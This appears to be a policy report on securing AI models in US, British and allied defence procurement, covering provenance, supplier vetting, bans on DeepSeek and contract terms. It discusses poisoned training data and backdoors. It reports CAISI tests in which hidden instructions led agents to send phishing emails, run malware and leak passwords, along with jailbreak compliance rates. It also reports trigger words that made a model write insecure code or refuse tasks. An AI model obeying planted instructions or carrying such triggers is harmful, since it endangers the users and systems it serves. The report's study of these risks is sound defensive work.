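Training a model on many chips does not give the same result twice. Computers round off decimals, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. On an ordinary machine, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes to 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) comes to 0.6. Thousands of processors finish their sums in a different order on each run, and the rounding differences grow over millions of training steps. Two runs on the same data, with no tampering, therefore produce different weights and different hashes. If an outsider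 repeats the training and gets a different hash, the mismatch does not show whether anyone tampered with the model.

*Artificial intelligence and machine learning* (2025), joint guidance led by the Australian Signals Directorate, recommends that developers release a model's components with build instructions, so that users can build the model themselves and verify it with a checksum, a code much like a hash. This can work for steps that always give the same output, such as converting a file format, and engineers can make small training runs repeatable by giving up some speed. But to rebuild a leading commercial model, a buyer would need the developer's secret data and tens of millions of dollars' worth of computing. Even an exact rebuild would not expose poisoned data, because training on that data again would reproduce the backdoor.

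Developers can issue signed statements about how they trained a model. Two established schemes for software, SLSA and in-toto, work this way. But Cesarano and Monperrus argue that such statements only shift trust from the model file to whoever signs the statement. An intruder who controls the training cluster can poison the training run and still get a valid signed statement.

The other difficulty is that a model can have several ancestors. A distilled model descends from both the stronger model that supplied the answers and the dataset of prompts. Engineers can also merge several models by averaging their weights, and the result inherits from all of them. If a contractor merges three open-weight models, one of which a stranger distilled from a fourth, the agency has four developers' data to worry about, and the stranger may never have mentioned the fourth model. Cesarano and Monperrus say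 that SLSA and in-toto were built for products with a single parent and repeatable steps, and that bills of materials describe each item but don't link the items into a full family tree.

One proposal would have developers use ordinary hashes for every step that can be repeated exactly, such as cleaning data or converting files, and reserve signed statements for the training itself. Special hardware could certify which program and data a training run used. That would make the account harder to fake, but nobody has done it at the scale of the largest models. It would also rely on the same sort of chip protection that researchers broke in 2025.

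### The CETaS system card

A bill of materials lists what is in a system, but somebody still has to decide whether the system is fit for use. In January 2024, the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at the Alan Turing Institute proposed a way for British national security bodies to make that decision, in *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024). The paper draws on a literature review, interviews with 28 people from government, industry and universities, and a workshop with 11 industry representatives, all carried out between June and September 2023.

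Powell and Oswald compared three kinds of document. Model cards, the short descriptions common on Hugging Face, are easy to fill in but often mix evidence with opinion. Developers' system cards cover more than the model, but can be so loosely organised that readers do not notice what is missing. Formal safety arguments, which engineers use for aircraft and similar systems, tie each claim to evidence but take great effort to write and read. Powell and Oswald's template is a system card with fixed headings, and they ask for evidence under each.

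| Part of the card | What goes in it |
|---|---|
| Summary | Purpose, responsible staff, main concerns, optionally rated red, amber or green |
| Mission and legal compliance | Who will use the system and for what, alternatives without AI, legal powers, necessity and proportionality |
| Supply chain | Who did each stage of the work; origin of data, models, hardware and computing power; risk assessment |
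| Performance and security | Test results and why those tests suit the task; attack tests; remaining security risks |
| Ethics | Fairness, transparency and accountability, empowerment, privacy |
| Continuing requirements | Staff training, monitoring, dates for updates and reviews |

Ideally the supplier and the agency fill in the card together, though the agency completes the legal part alone. For sensitive uses, at least one person at the supplier should hold a security clearance. Different staff then review the card, and they need technical, legal and ethical expertise between them. For ReportDraft, they might ask why the base model's training data is unknown, run their own tests on real reporting tasks, and visit the labelling company. If the supplier will not answer, the agency fills in what it can and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. The reviewers review the card again whenever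 the supplier updates the model or the agency wants to use it for something new.

Interviewees told Powell and Oswald that agencies lack people who can judge the evidence, and that a card could become a formality that gives false confidence. They also report that methods for proving an AI system is secure were immature, and that British agencies had not yet agreed on a final set of ethical principles. The template still needed trials on real systems and a guide to acceptable evidence, which they left for later work. It includes precision and recall, two standard measures of a classifier's errors, which suit a system that labels vehicles better than an agent that writes and runs code.

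The British government lists the framework in its public portfolio of AI assurance techniques. That entry, the Alan Turing Institute's *Assurance of third-party AI systems for UK national security*, gives two limitations: the method takes a lot of expertise and staff time, and suppliers may be reluctant to share what they know. The listing is not evidence that any agency uses the method.

### When suppliers will not disclose their training data

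A government official told Powell and Oswald that the origin of data was the "biggest issue" with third-party AI. Developers have commercial reasons to keep it secret, because the choice of data helps make one model better than another and a full list might invite copyright claims. Sometimes they cannot disclose it, as a licence may forbid it or another company may have filtered the data beforehand without recording its history. Friedman and Leiserson expect that information about origins will often be missing from the suppliers whose models people use most.

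The objection is strong against full publication, but an agency would gain less from that than it might seem. No analyst could read trillions of tokens to find 250 poisoned documents. Answers to narrower questions would usually be more useful, and a developer can give them without handing over the data. An agency could ask which companies labelled the data, who could alter it, and whether the developer used a particular dataset later found to be poisoned.

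The cheapest arrangement is for the developer to keep its own records and formally attest to the answers. Friedman and Leiserson note that laws against false claims to government could punish a developer that lies, if the requirement is clear. They also acknowledge that vague requirements and self-certification may not give companies enough reason to keep good records. A developer that does not know about the poisoning can also make a false attestation in good faith.

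Confidential disclosure allows closer checks. Powell and Oswald suggest contracts that allow audits and spot checks, including by independent third parties, with the supplier's secrets held in escrow or another protected setting. An auditor could read samples, search for known bad sources, and interview the people who approved changes. If the developer gave the auditor a signed hash of the dataset before training began, the auditor could detect whether the developer later presented a cleaner version. The auditor would still have to trust that the developer trained the model on that dataset and nothing else.

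An independent audit also lets many customers rely on one inspection, which helps when each has few experts. But the auditor would hold several developers' secrets and become an obvious target for spies. It would also probably miss rare poisoned examples, because it checks only samples of the data. Audits are better suited to finding careless practice, such as a labelling company letting anyone change a label without a second person's approval.

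Agencies can reasonably demand much more information about fine-tuning data than about a base model's original training data. The fine-tuning sets are small enough to inspect, the contractor or the agency chose them, and the experiments on backdoors suggest that an insider could do a lot of harm with a few hundred examples. Few excuses for leaving those fields blank would be convincing. For the original training data of a large commercial model, an agency may have to accept "unknown" and limit what the model can do, or choose another model. It can also examine the supplier more closely, which Sherman (2025) calls "Know Your Supplier" in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council. Sherman recommends this alongside better filtering of training data, because access controls and encryption do not stop a developer from training on poisoned data.

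## Vetting suppliers and banning foreign models

Governments were vetting and banning suppliers long before they bought AI. They examine a company's owners, staff and premises before trusting it with secrets, and they refuse to deal with some companies because of where they come from. These methods cover only the supplier, so an agency still has to find out separately what the model does.

### How a company gets a clearance

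In the United States, a company must get a facility clearance before it can access classified information. A government agency or an already cleared contractor has to sponsor the company and explain why the work involves secrets. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), the Pentagon body that vetted Anthropic, then reviews the company.

DCSA first examines a company's ownership. The company uses a form, the SF 328, to declare foreign shareholders with 5 per cent or more of any class of shares, foreign directors, foreign debts and large foreign customers. Reviewers trace holding companies and funds back to the people who ultimately benefit, because a hostile state is unlikely to invest under its own name. Many AI developers have raised money abroad. Qatar's sovereign wealth fund, for instance, joined Anthropic's funding round in September 2025. A minority stake like that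 does not by itself give an investor control.

The reviewers then ask whether any foreign interest could steer the company. SmallGovCon's *Proposed Updates to DFARS Regarding Foreign Ownership, Control, or Influence* quotes the official definition, which covers direct or indirect power held through shares, contracts or a say in who sits on the board. A company under such influence can often still qualify by limiting the foreign owner's power. A minority investor might accept a board resolution that keeps it away from classified work, while a foreign parent company might have to hand its votes to Pentagon-approved American citizens. Companies controlled by a foreign government face a stricter rule under the Department of Defense's *DoD RFO Deviation Part 09*, which bars them from winning national security contracts that require the most closely protected information unless the Secretary of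 Defense grants a waiver.

The head of the company and its security officer also need personal clearances at the same level as the company's, and so does every employee who will handle classified material. Investigators look into their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct. Most of a developer's employees never go through this. The engineers who choose training data for a commercial model work on an unclassified product, so they may have no clearance. Yet they are better placed to plant a backdoor than the cleared colleagues who install the model for the government.

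Subcontractors that handle classified material need clearances. Under the Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), the Secretary of Defense or the head of a military service can also order a prime contractor to exclude a particular subcontractor from work on national security systems. The official must first have an intelligence assessment of the risk, find in writing that no milder measure is reasonably available, and notify Congress. The Pentagon relied on the same law when it designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in 2026.

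A cleared company needs further approval to keep classified material on its own premises. Inspectors check its locks, alarms and safes, and officials accredit its computers separately. A developer whose model runs only on government machines may need few of these checks.

Anthropic's review took 18 months and ended in a Top Secret clearance. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recorded only these two facts, so it is not public which step took the longest. Anthropic already prohibited the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare when the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency granted the clearance, and the Pentagon had not identified any supply chain risk from the company before 2 March 2026.

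### Checking more companies, less deeply

DCSA has mostly checked for foreign control at companies with classified work. A proposed Pentagon rule (Federal Register, 2026) would extend the check to contractors and subcontractors on unclassified contracts worth more than $5 million. A company that could reduce its foreign-control risk would have 90 days from the contract award to do so.

The Pentagon found that an average of 3,774 companies a year had won such contracts. It assumed two bidders for each award and five subcontractors for each bidder, for a total of 37,740 companies. Mondaq's *Got It Covered* estimates that DCSA's caseload would rise from roughly 2,000 a year to 41,000. Most of these reviews would be much lighter than Anthropic's, but a twentyfold increase would still leave little time to trace complicated investments unless DCSA hired many more people. Covington's *Proposed Rule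 Issued to Implement Expanded FOCI Disclosure and Risk Mitigation Requirements* (2026) anticipated a final rule later that year.

The proposal also exempts commercial products and services unless a senior official decides that a contract puts national security at risk. In May the Pentagon had not yet chosen that official. AI developers mostly sell commercial products, so many of them could be exempt from the new check.

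In July 2026 the Pentagon relaxed another check by suspending the next phase of its programme for certifying contractors' cyber security. That phase would have brought in more outside assessors. Agencies can still require contractors to assess themselves. Freshfields, a law firm, had predicted in January that the Pentagon would extend the programme to AI.

### Section 1532 and DeepSeek

Congress has dealt with some foreign developers more quickly, by banning their models. Section 1532 of the defence act for 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, bans the models of DeepSeek and of High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund that founded DeepSeek. The ban also covers successors to those models, and any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds a stake of at least 20 per cent.

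U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532* treats other foreign developers more leniently.

| | DeepSeek and High Flyer | Other covered AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who they are | The two companies, and those High Flyer owns, funds, supports or has a 20 per cent stake in | Companies based in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, under those states' unmitigated influence, or on certain US government lists |
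| The Secretary of Defense's duty within 30 days | To require removal of their AI from Pentagon systems and devices | To consider guidance removing any AI that the Secretary finds a risk |
| Contractors' duty | Not to use their AI in performing a Pentagon contract | The same, but only if the Secretary issues the guidance |

The FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act does not automatically ban Alibaba's Qwen models or Moonshot's Kimi. Some summaries are broader than the act: Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026), WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* and the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) all describe a general ban on AI from the four countries. A cautious contractor might still avoid these models, because Freshfields' lawyers expect companies to have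 to certify compliance, and a false certificate can lead to heavy penalties.

The Secretary can waive the ban case by case for scientific research, for testing and analysis, for military operations including counterintelligence, and for "mission critical functions". The Secretary must then take steps to reduce the risk. These broad grounds sensibly let the Pentagon keep studying DeepSeek's models, but "mission critical functions" could cover almost any system that a commander considered essential.

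For the intelligence agencies, U.S. Congress' *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6604* gave the Director of National Intelligence 60 days to write guidelines for removing the DeepSeek "application", and any successor application or service, from national security systems. This wording is narrower than that of Section 1532, which covers any AI that DeepSeek developed, including weights on an isolated machine. Under Section 6604, a CIA contractor that ran those weights in its own program could argue that it was not using DeepSeek's application.

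There is little public evidence of how the Pentagon has carried out Section 1532. It does not appear to have published a removal order or guidance on the other covered companies, though internal orders may exist. When it revised its supply chain contracting rules in July 2026, it listed six laws as the basis for the rules' restrictions on Chinese military companies, but not Section 1532. The ban still binds contractors because Congress addressed it to them directly. Without a standard contract clause, however, contracting officers have no common way to make a company declare which models it uses.

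The July rules do carry out a related ban. Since 30 June, contracting officers have been barred from awarding new contracts to companies on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies, which includes Alibaba. Alibaba sued, and a federal court temporarily lifted one consequence of its listing, a bar on contracts with companies that employ Alibaba's lobbyists, but the other consequences still apply. But the ban covers contracts with Alibaba, with an exception for components. Anyone can download Qwen without a contract, so a company that built a product for the Pentagon on it would probably not break this rule.

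Civilian agencies may end up with a broader ban. A draft contract clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), defines "American AI Systems" as those developed and produced in the United States. According to Burr & Forman's *GSA Releases Draft AI Clause Ahead of Upcoming MAS Refresh*, contractors could use only these systems, and the ban on foreign AI would cover components that non-US companies develop or control. The draft does not make clear when a system counts as American. Read literally, it would exclude French and British models as well as Chinese ones.

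### British, Australian and Chinese restrictions

Britain relies on general powers that do not name any country. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, an investor must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI. Ministers can also examine other deals and block or reverse them. In July 2022 they stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. That November they ordered Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker, to sell most of its stake in Britain's largest chip factory.

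The Procurement Act 2023 lets ministers put a supplier that threatens national security on a debarment list. British companies that keep material classified SECRET or above on their own premises also need a facility clearance, much as American companies do. These rules apply to owners, contracts and buildings. A contractor that downloads a free Chinese model may not trigger any of them, so a British agency would have to find the model by asking what is inside the product.

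On 4 February 2025, Australia's Department of Home Affairs ordered government bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from their systems and devices, and to prevent new installations. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said the order was a response to the risk and that the government's approach did not depend on the country a product came from. That is a useful principle, though the order named only DeepSeek.

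China has restricted American chips more tightly than American models. In 2023 it barred operators of critical infrastructure from buying memory chips from the American company Micron, and its list of approved processors for government computers left out Intel and AMD. In November 2025 Reuters reported that Beijing had told new state-funded data centres to use only Chinese AI chips, and that projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove foreign ones. Security is probably only part of the reason, because the policy also guarantees customers for Chinese chipmakers.

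American developers do not offer ChatGPT or Claude in China, and Chinese regulators must approve chatbots before companies offer them to the public there. People in China can get around both barriers by using open-weight models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's main research academy, had built a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT on Meta's Llama. At least for research, they had accepted the kind of foreign model that Congress would not let the Pentagon use.

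### Tests of Chinese models

A ban by origin makes the most sense if models from one country are more dangerous than those from elsewhere. The main public evidence on this comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government testing office within NIST. The White House has instructed it to evaluate Chinese models and look for security flaws and foreign influence in them.

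In September 2025 NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and reported large differences in security. In one test, CAISI gave agents an ordinary task and planted malicious instructions in the material they read. Agents built on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed those instructions 12 times as often on average as agents built on leading American models. In the simulation, the DeepSeek agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away passwords. When prompted with a common jailbreak, wording meant to get around safety training, R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models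 did.

The last result depends on language. When CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later, its answers agreed with about 26 per cent of the party's talking points in Chinese but only 7 per cent in English. An analyst using it to summarise Chinese documents might therefore get more slanted summaries than an English-language test would suggest.

By July 2026 some of the security gap had closed. For CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), testers hid hijacking instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents, and tried 31 publicly known attacks. None succeeded against GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model. When CAISI then used software that kept generating new attacks, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models tested, but not as long as the closed American ones. It also refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but never refused when testers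 gave it the practical task of building an attack on a browser component.

The models in these tests differed in more than nationality. The Chinese models were open-weight, and most of the American ones were closed. In the GLM security tests, CAISI also ran the American models with the extra filters that their developers add for the public, but tested GLM-5.2 as downloaded. An agency that installs an American model on its own machines may not get all those filters. Some of the American models' measured advantage therefore comes from the finished commercial product and may not carry over to a classified system.

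Models from the same country also differ in risk. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT, a Chinese state research institute, tested 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu (now Z.ai). CAICT rated one model's risk as controllable, three as low and nine as medium. A buyer who knew only that all 15 came from China would miss these differences.

Some official warnings are weaker evidence than they sound. Taiwan's National Security Bureau warned that five Chinese models could write scripts for attacking networks (The Hacker News, 2025), but any strong coding model can do this, including American ones. In CAISI's tests of attacks on browser software, the Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 21 per cent and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 57 per cent.

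### Code written under political prompts

The security company CrowdStrike tested whether background information in a prompt affected the security of the code DeepSeek-R1 wrote, an effect that ordinary tests could easily miss. According to TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago*, the researchers combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 sets of trigger words and ran every combination five times, for a total of 30,250 tests. They scored each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable).

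CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* reports that R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19 per cent of cases when the prompt contained no trigger words. The rate rose to 27.2 per cent when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet. That increase of 43 per cent is less than the 50 per cent in the headline of VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*. R1 also refused 45 per cent of requests connected with Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned by Beijing, even though its written reasoning contained a plan for a valid answer. When asked for a website for a Uyghur community centre, it produced a working site that did not check who was logging in.

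The Tibet result should be treated with some caution. If CrowdStrike divided the tests evenly, each set of trigger words received 250 answers, so about 68 were vulnerable with the Tibet prompt, compared with about 48 expected at the baseline rate. Among 121 sets, a few gaps of that size could arise by chance, though chance is a less likely explanation for the refusals.

CrowdStrike doubts that DeepSeek deliberately taught R1 to write insecure code. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code when prompts touch on topics China considers politically* quotes the company's suggestion that the flaws may be a side effect of training R1 to follow the party's line, as Chinese rules require. That training may have taught the model to associate certain words with bad behaviour in general.

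A side effect can still harm a defence user. Officers write about Taiwan, Tibet and the Chinese army far more often than most programmers do, so such triggers would come up in their everyday work. CrowdStrike tested the downloadable model rather than DeepSeek's app, so isolating the machine would not remove the problem. The study covers only one model, from January 2025, and an agency would have to repeat it on any later model it was considering. American developers also train their models on what to refuse, so it would be worth running the same test on those models, using politically charged American subjects.

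### The argument over bans by origin

Supporters of bans point out that a hostile state can compel its companies to help it. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations and citizens to support state intelligence work, and a Chinese developer is unlikely to defeat such a demand in court. This is a strong reason to keep officials off DeepSeek's app, which depends on the company's servers. It is a weaker reason to ban downloaded weights, because they cannot send anything to Beijing by themselves and the state would have had to arrange any tampering before the developer released them.

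Opponents of bans answer that an agency can isolate downloaded weights and test them. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 this way, on servers it controlled. The value of such tests depends on how many planted backdoors they would catch.

An invented example shows why that matters. Suppose that 1 in 1,000 models from trusted suppliers contains a backdoor, compared with 1 in 100 from companies in a hostile state. As in the earlier example, the detector catches 90 per cent of backdoors and wrongly flags 5 per cent of clean models. If a model from the hostile state passes, the chance that it has a backdoor falls to about 1 in 940, roughly the same as for an untested model from a trusted supplier. But if the detector catches only 10 per cent of the backdoors that a capable state would plant, the chance after a pass is still about 1 in 105, and the model's origin is much more informative than the test. Detectors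 have done poorly on language models, so the second case is probably more realistic for a backdoor from a skilled intelligence service. That favours banning models from hostile states in sensitive systems.

The Pentagon also loses little from the ban at present, because it can buy the leading American models, and CAISI estimated in spring 2026 that DeepSeek V4 was about eight months behind them. An agency that needs weights it can alter and keep could lose more, because CAISI judged GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model in the world when it came out. Allied governments that don't want to depend on American companies could also lose more from such a ban.

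A ban on foreign models does not reduce the risks in American models, which may have learned from the same poisoned web pages or from data labelled by the same contractors. An agency that treated American origin as proof of safety would be worse off than one that tested every model.

Bans on foreign models are hardest to enforce against derivatives. Luong (2026) counts more than 100,000 models on Hugging Face that descend from Qwen in *Two Loops*, a paper for a US congressional commission. Some derivatives have American publishers. In February 2025, for example, Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 that it had retrained to answer questions R1 avoided. Congress banned AI "developed by" DeepSeek but did not specify whether that includes such a model.

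Contractors faced a similar problem when the Pentagon banned Anthropic's products. A government contracts lawyer warned in The Star's *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) that companies might struggle to make sure their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. Retrained weights are even harder to recognise because the files may not name the original developer. To enforce a ban on DeepSeek, the Pentagon would need contractors to list every known parent model in an AI bill of materials.

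## Acquisition rules, contract terms and acceptance tests

A contractor supplying a model has to list the models it was derived from only if the contract requires it. At the end of 2026, most of the American rules that could impose such a requirement were unfinished, so an agency's protection depended heavily on the contract it negotiated and the tests it ran before accepting a model.

### Three duties in the defence act for 2026

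Congress passes a defence act every year, so members who want rules on AI often put them there. In *The NDAA*, Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) count nearly two dozen AI provisions in the act for 2026, many of which aim to speed up adoption. Besides the ban on DeepSeek in Section 1532, three provisions directly concern the security of what the Pentagon buys.

| Section | What the Secretary of Defense must do | Deadline |
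|---|---|---|
| 1512 | Adopt a department-wide policy for securing AI | 16 June 2026 |
| 1512 | Review how well the department secures its AI and report to Congress | 31 August 2026 |
| 1513 | Write a security framework for AI and change the contracting rules so that contractors must follow it | None, but a progress report was due on 16 June 2026 |
| 1533 | Set up a team from across the department to assess AI models and write a common framework for doing so | June 2026 for the team |

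Section 1512 mainly concerns the department's own conduct. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, requires the policy to address threats including malicious code in model files, tampering, prompt injection and supply chain attacks. The report to Congress must also cover AI that staff use without permission.

Section 1513 covers companies that develop, deploy, store or host AI under an agreement with the Pentagon. According to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), its framework must address poisoned data, counterfeit parts, theft and insider threats, and must cover weights, source code and training data. Contractors would have to protect the most capable systems to a standard similar to that for national security systems. Few commercial developers are likely to be near that standard now.

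Two features could weaken Section 1513. The Secretary must weigh the security benefits against any slowing of AI development, and Congress did not specify how much either should count, so a framework with light requirements would be easy to defend. The definition of a covered company also depends on an agreement with the Pentagon, so a developer that sells only through a prime contractor might fall outside it unless the new rules make the prime contractor pass the duties on.

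The team under Section 1533 has the broadest task. According to the Congressional Research Service, the team's framework must include standards for performance, testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with the department's ethical principles.

The Pentagon does not appear to have published the policy, either framework or an announcement of the team. *Binders won't stop bullets*, a Washington Examiner commentary on Section 1513, noted that the June deadline for the progress report had passed. The department may have met its deadlines privately, since it can send reports to congressional committees without releasing them. But contractors cannot follow a framework they have not seen, and no public contracting rule yet implements Section 1513.

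### The precedent of contractor cyber security

Congress told the Pentagon to base the AI framework, as far as it could, on its existing scheme for contractors, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). That scheme has moved slowly. Contractors that held sensitive unclassified information had to meet 110 security requirements by the end of 2017, but they largely assessed their own compliance. In 2019 the Pentagon announced that outside assessors would check compliance. It published the first version of CMMC in January 2020, replaced it with a simpler one in November 2021, and began writing the scheme into contracts only in November 2025, at first mostly requiring self-assessments.

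The July suspension delayed the wider use of outside assessors, which had been due in November 2026, after complaints about the burden on small contractors (Singsit, *US DoW suspends CMMC Phase II requirements for defence contractors*, 2026). The Pentagon also began a 60-day review (Wakeman, *Pentagon halts Phase 2 of cybersecurity certification program, launches 60-day ‘reform’ review*, 2026). By late October a task force had outlined short- and medium-term steps to fix the scheme's long-standing problems (Federal News Network, *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC*, 2026). The Pentagon still did not generally require an outside check seven years after the announcement.

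An AI scheme could move faster than CMMC because it would have far fewer companies to assess. By the Pentagon's estimate, CMMC covers more than 200,000 companies, many of them small businesses, while perhaps a dozen developers make the models that the Pentagon most wants. However, Akin Gump's *Cyber Protections Set to Advance in Must-Pass Defense Legislation* describes Section 866 of the same act, in which Congress gave the Pentagon until 1 June 2026 to standardise its cyber security requirements and reduce those specific to individual contracts. Officials drafting AI requirements will therefore have to explain why AI needs separate ones.

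### Rules for the intelligence agencies

The intelligence agencies have their own annual authorisation act, which Congress attached to the defence act for 2026. Besides the removal of DeepSeek's application, the Congressional Research Service describes three duties:

- Section 6601 makes the director of the NSA write guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by hostile states, including through the supply chain.
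- Section 6602 has the intelligence community's chief information and AI officers identify widely used AI systems that other agencies could adopt, and write policies and contract terms to support this.
- Section 6603 covers publicly available models in classified settings and calls for policies on testing standards for common uses.

Shared contract terms should help smaller agencies, which have little bargaining power with a large developer. Sharing systems also avoids repeated checks, but it spreads mistakes. If one agency approves a model for translating documents and another adopts it for assessing threats, the first agency's tests provide little evidence about how well the model assesses threats, and a backdoor in the model would be present in both agencies' systems.

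The testing standards must cover nine qualities, including performance, safety, lawfulness and trustworthiness. Resistance to tampering is not listed by name, so the agencies will need to connect the tests to the NSA's guidance themselves. Several of the nine, such as "appropriateness", have no agreed measure. *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, praises the act's requirement to track how intelligence AI performs, which could at least expose a model that tests well but performs badly in use.

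The agencies do not appear to have published a common assurance standard under these sections. The British system card is the closest public template, but it is a proposal, and American agencies have no duty to use it.

### The bill for 2027

On 8 December 2026 the leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released negotiated text for the next defence act. The Senate committee had approved its version on 16 June, and the House had passed its own on 22 July. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reported that both chambers released versions on 8 December and that differences remained. The text was still a bill at that point and would not be binding unless both chambers passed the same version and the president signed it.

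Section 234 of the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) would create a pilot programme for automated tools that manage data security in AI systems. Such tools typically find where sensitive data is stored and who can access it. They could show that too many people have access to a fine-tuning dataset, but not that someone has already poisoned it. Sections 217 and 218, which concern testing in general, would provide for a shared repository, regional test hubs and changes to an alternative testing route for certain programmes. The bill also contains an intelligence authorisation act for 2027.

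### Does the software pathway fit AI?

Many of the Pentagon's software programmes follow the Software Acquisition Pathway, a set of rules from 2020 for developing software in short cycles of building, testing and release. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines whether those rules give a programme office enough direction to buy AI.

The study used two invented programmes because studying real ones would have taken years and required access to internal records. One was an AI system that combines imagery, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, and often has a poor network connection. The other was an ordinary program that calculates fuel-saving flight plans from fixed rules. The study took both through the pathway's planning phase, when a programme office writes its strategies for buying, testing,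 protecting and maintaining a system. It drew on 20 policy documents and rated the guidance on each of five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

| Concern | Rating for the targeting system | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Data and rights to it | Partial | No minimum record of the training data's origin, label quality or versions |
| Testing | Explicit | The advice specific to AI sits outside the pathway's core rules |
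| Cyber security and traceability | Partial | No required record linking each release to its data, weights and software |
| Maintenance | Partial | No set trigger for retraining a declining model or approving it again |
| Human oversight | Partial | No required plan or review before development starts |

None of the five ratings was "absent". The pathway suits AI in some respects, since it already calls for frequent releases, continuous security testing and early planning for data rights. The same rules were generally adequate for the flight planner, which suggests that most of the gaps come from the special needs of AI rather than from general vagueness in the rules.

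The traceability gap could do the most harm to security. If the targeting system started to miss launchers, the programme office might be unable to tell whether the cause was poisoned data, altered weights or a fault in ordinary code. It might also lack the records to restore a working version. The maintenance gap makes such problems more likely, because an office could treat a new model as a routine software update and skip the tests the model needs.

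Lugo and Davis propose adding a branch for AI programmes to the pathway, with a required data annex, fixed triggers for retraining and renewed approval, and a record linking each model to its data. This would help offices that don't know what to ask for, although an experienced programme manager can already ask for all of it.

Only one of the two researchers assigned the ratings, because the other had much less experience of defence acquisition, so nobody checked whether a second expert would agree. They gathered the documents in November 2025, before the 2026 defence act became law. They say the findings may apply less to ready-made services such as GenAI.mil, which most of the Pentagon's AI users rely on. The study is good evidence of what the written rules leave out, but it does not show how programmes fill those gaps in practice.

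### Contract terms that decide security

When the Pentagon buys commercial software, it normally gets the developer's standard licence unless it negotiates better terms. A standard licence rarely gives a customer much right to inspect an AI model or keep an old version. The widely disputed "any lawful use" clause governs what an agency may do with a model and provides none of the terms below.

| Term | What it should secure | What the buyer loses without it |
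|---|---|---|
| Records | An AI bill of materials, file hashes, and the names of companies that labelled or altered the data | The ability to find every system that contains a compromised component |
| Test access | Permission to attack the model, enough queries to do it properly, outside testers and, where possible, the weights | Independent evidence; the agency has to rely on the supplier's own results |
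| Notice of changes | Warning before new weights, settings or filters, and time to retest | Any assurance that the model in use is the one it approved |
| Incident reports | Fixed deadlines for reporting theft, tampering and dangerous behaviour | Time to react; it may go on using a model that an enemy is studying |
| Data rights | Control of prompts, outputs and fine-tuning data, and a ban on the supplier training on them | Control of its secrets, and perhaps the data it needs to adapt another model |
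| Model rights | The right to keep, run and alter an installed copy, including a fine-tuned one | The ability to repair the model or return to an earlier version |
| Subcontractors' duties | The same duties for the developer, cloud provider and data companies | Most of the protection above, if the prime contractor is the only company bound by it |

The last term is easy to overlook. An agency might sign a strict contract with a prime contractor that gets its model from a developer on ordinary commercial terms. If a thief then copied the weights from the developer and nobody told the prime contractor, the prime contractor could not report the theft.

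In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a useful set of terms in memorandum M-25-22. According to Lugo and Davis's summary, it supports continued testing on data the agency controls, independent evaluation, the ability to return to an earlier version, and performance standards that a new version must meet before use. The memorandum exempts AI that forms part of a national security system, so a defence programme can copy the terms but has no duty to apply them to its most sensitive systems.

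Many Pentagon contractors already have to report cyber incidents within 72 hours. This rule mainly protects government information on contractors' computers, so it might not apply to the theft of model weights from a developer's commercial network.

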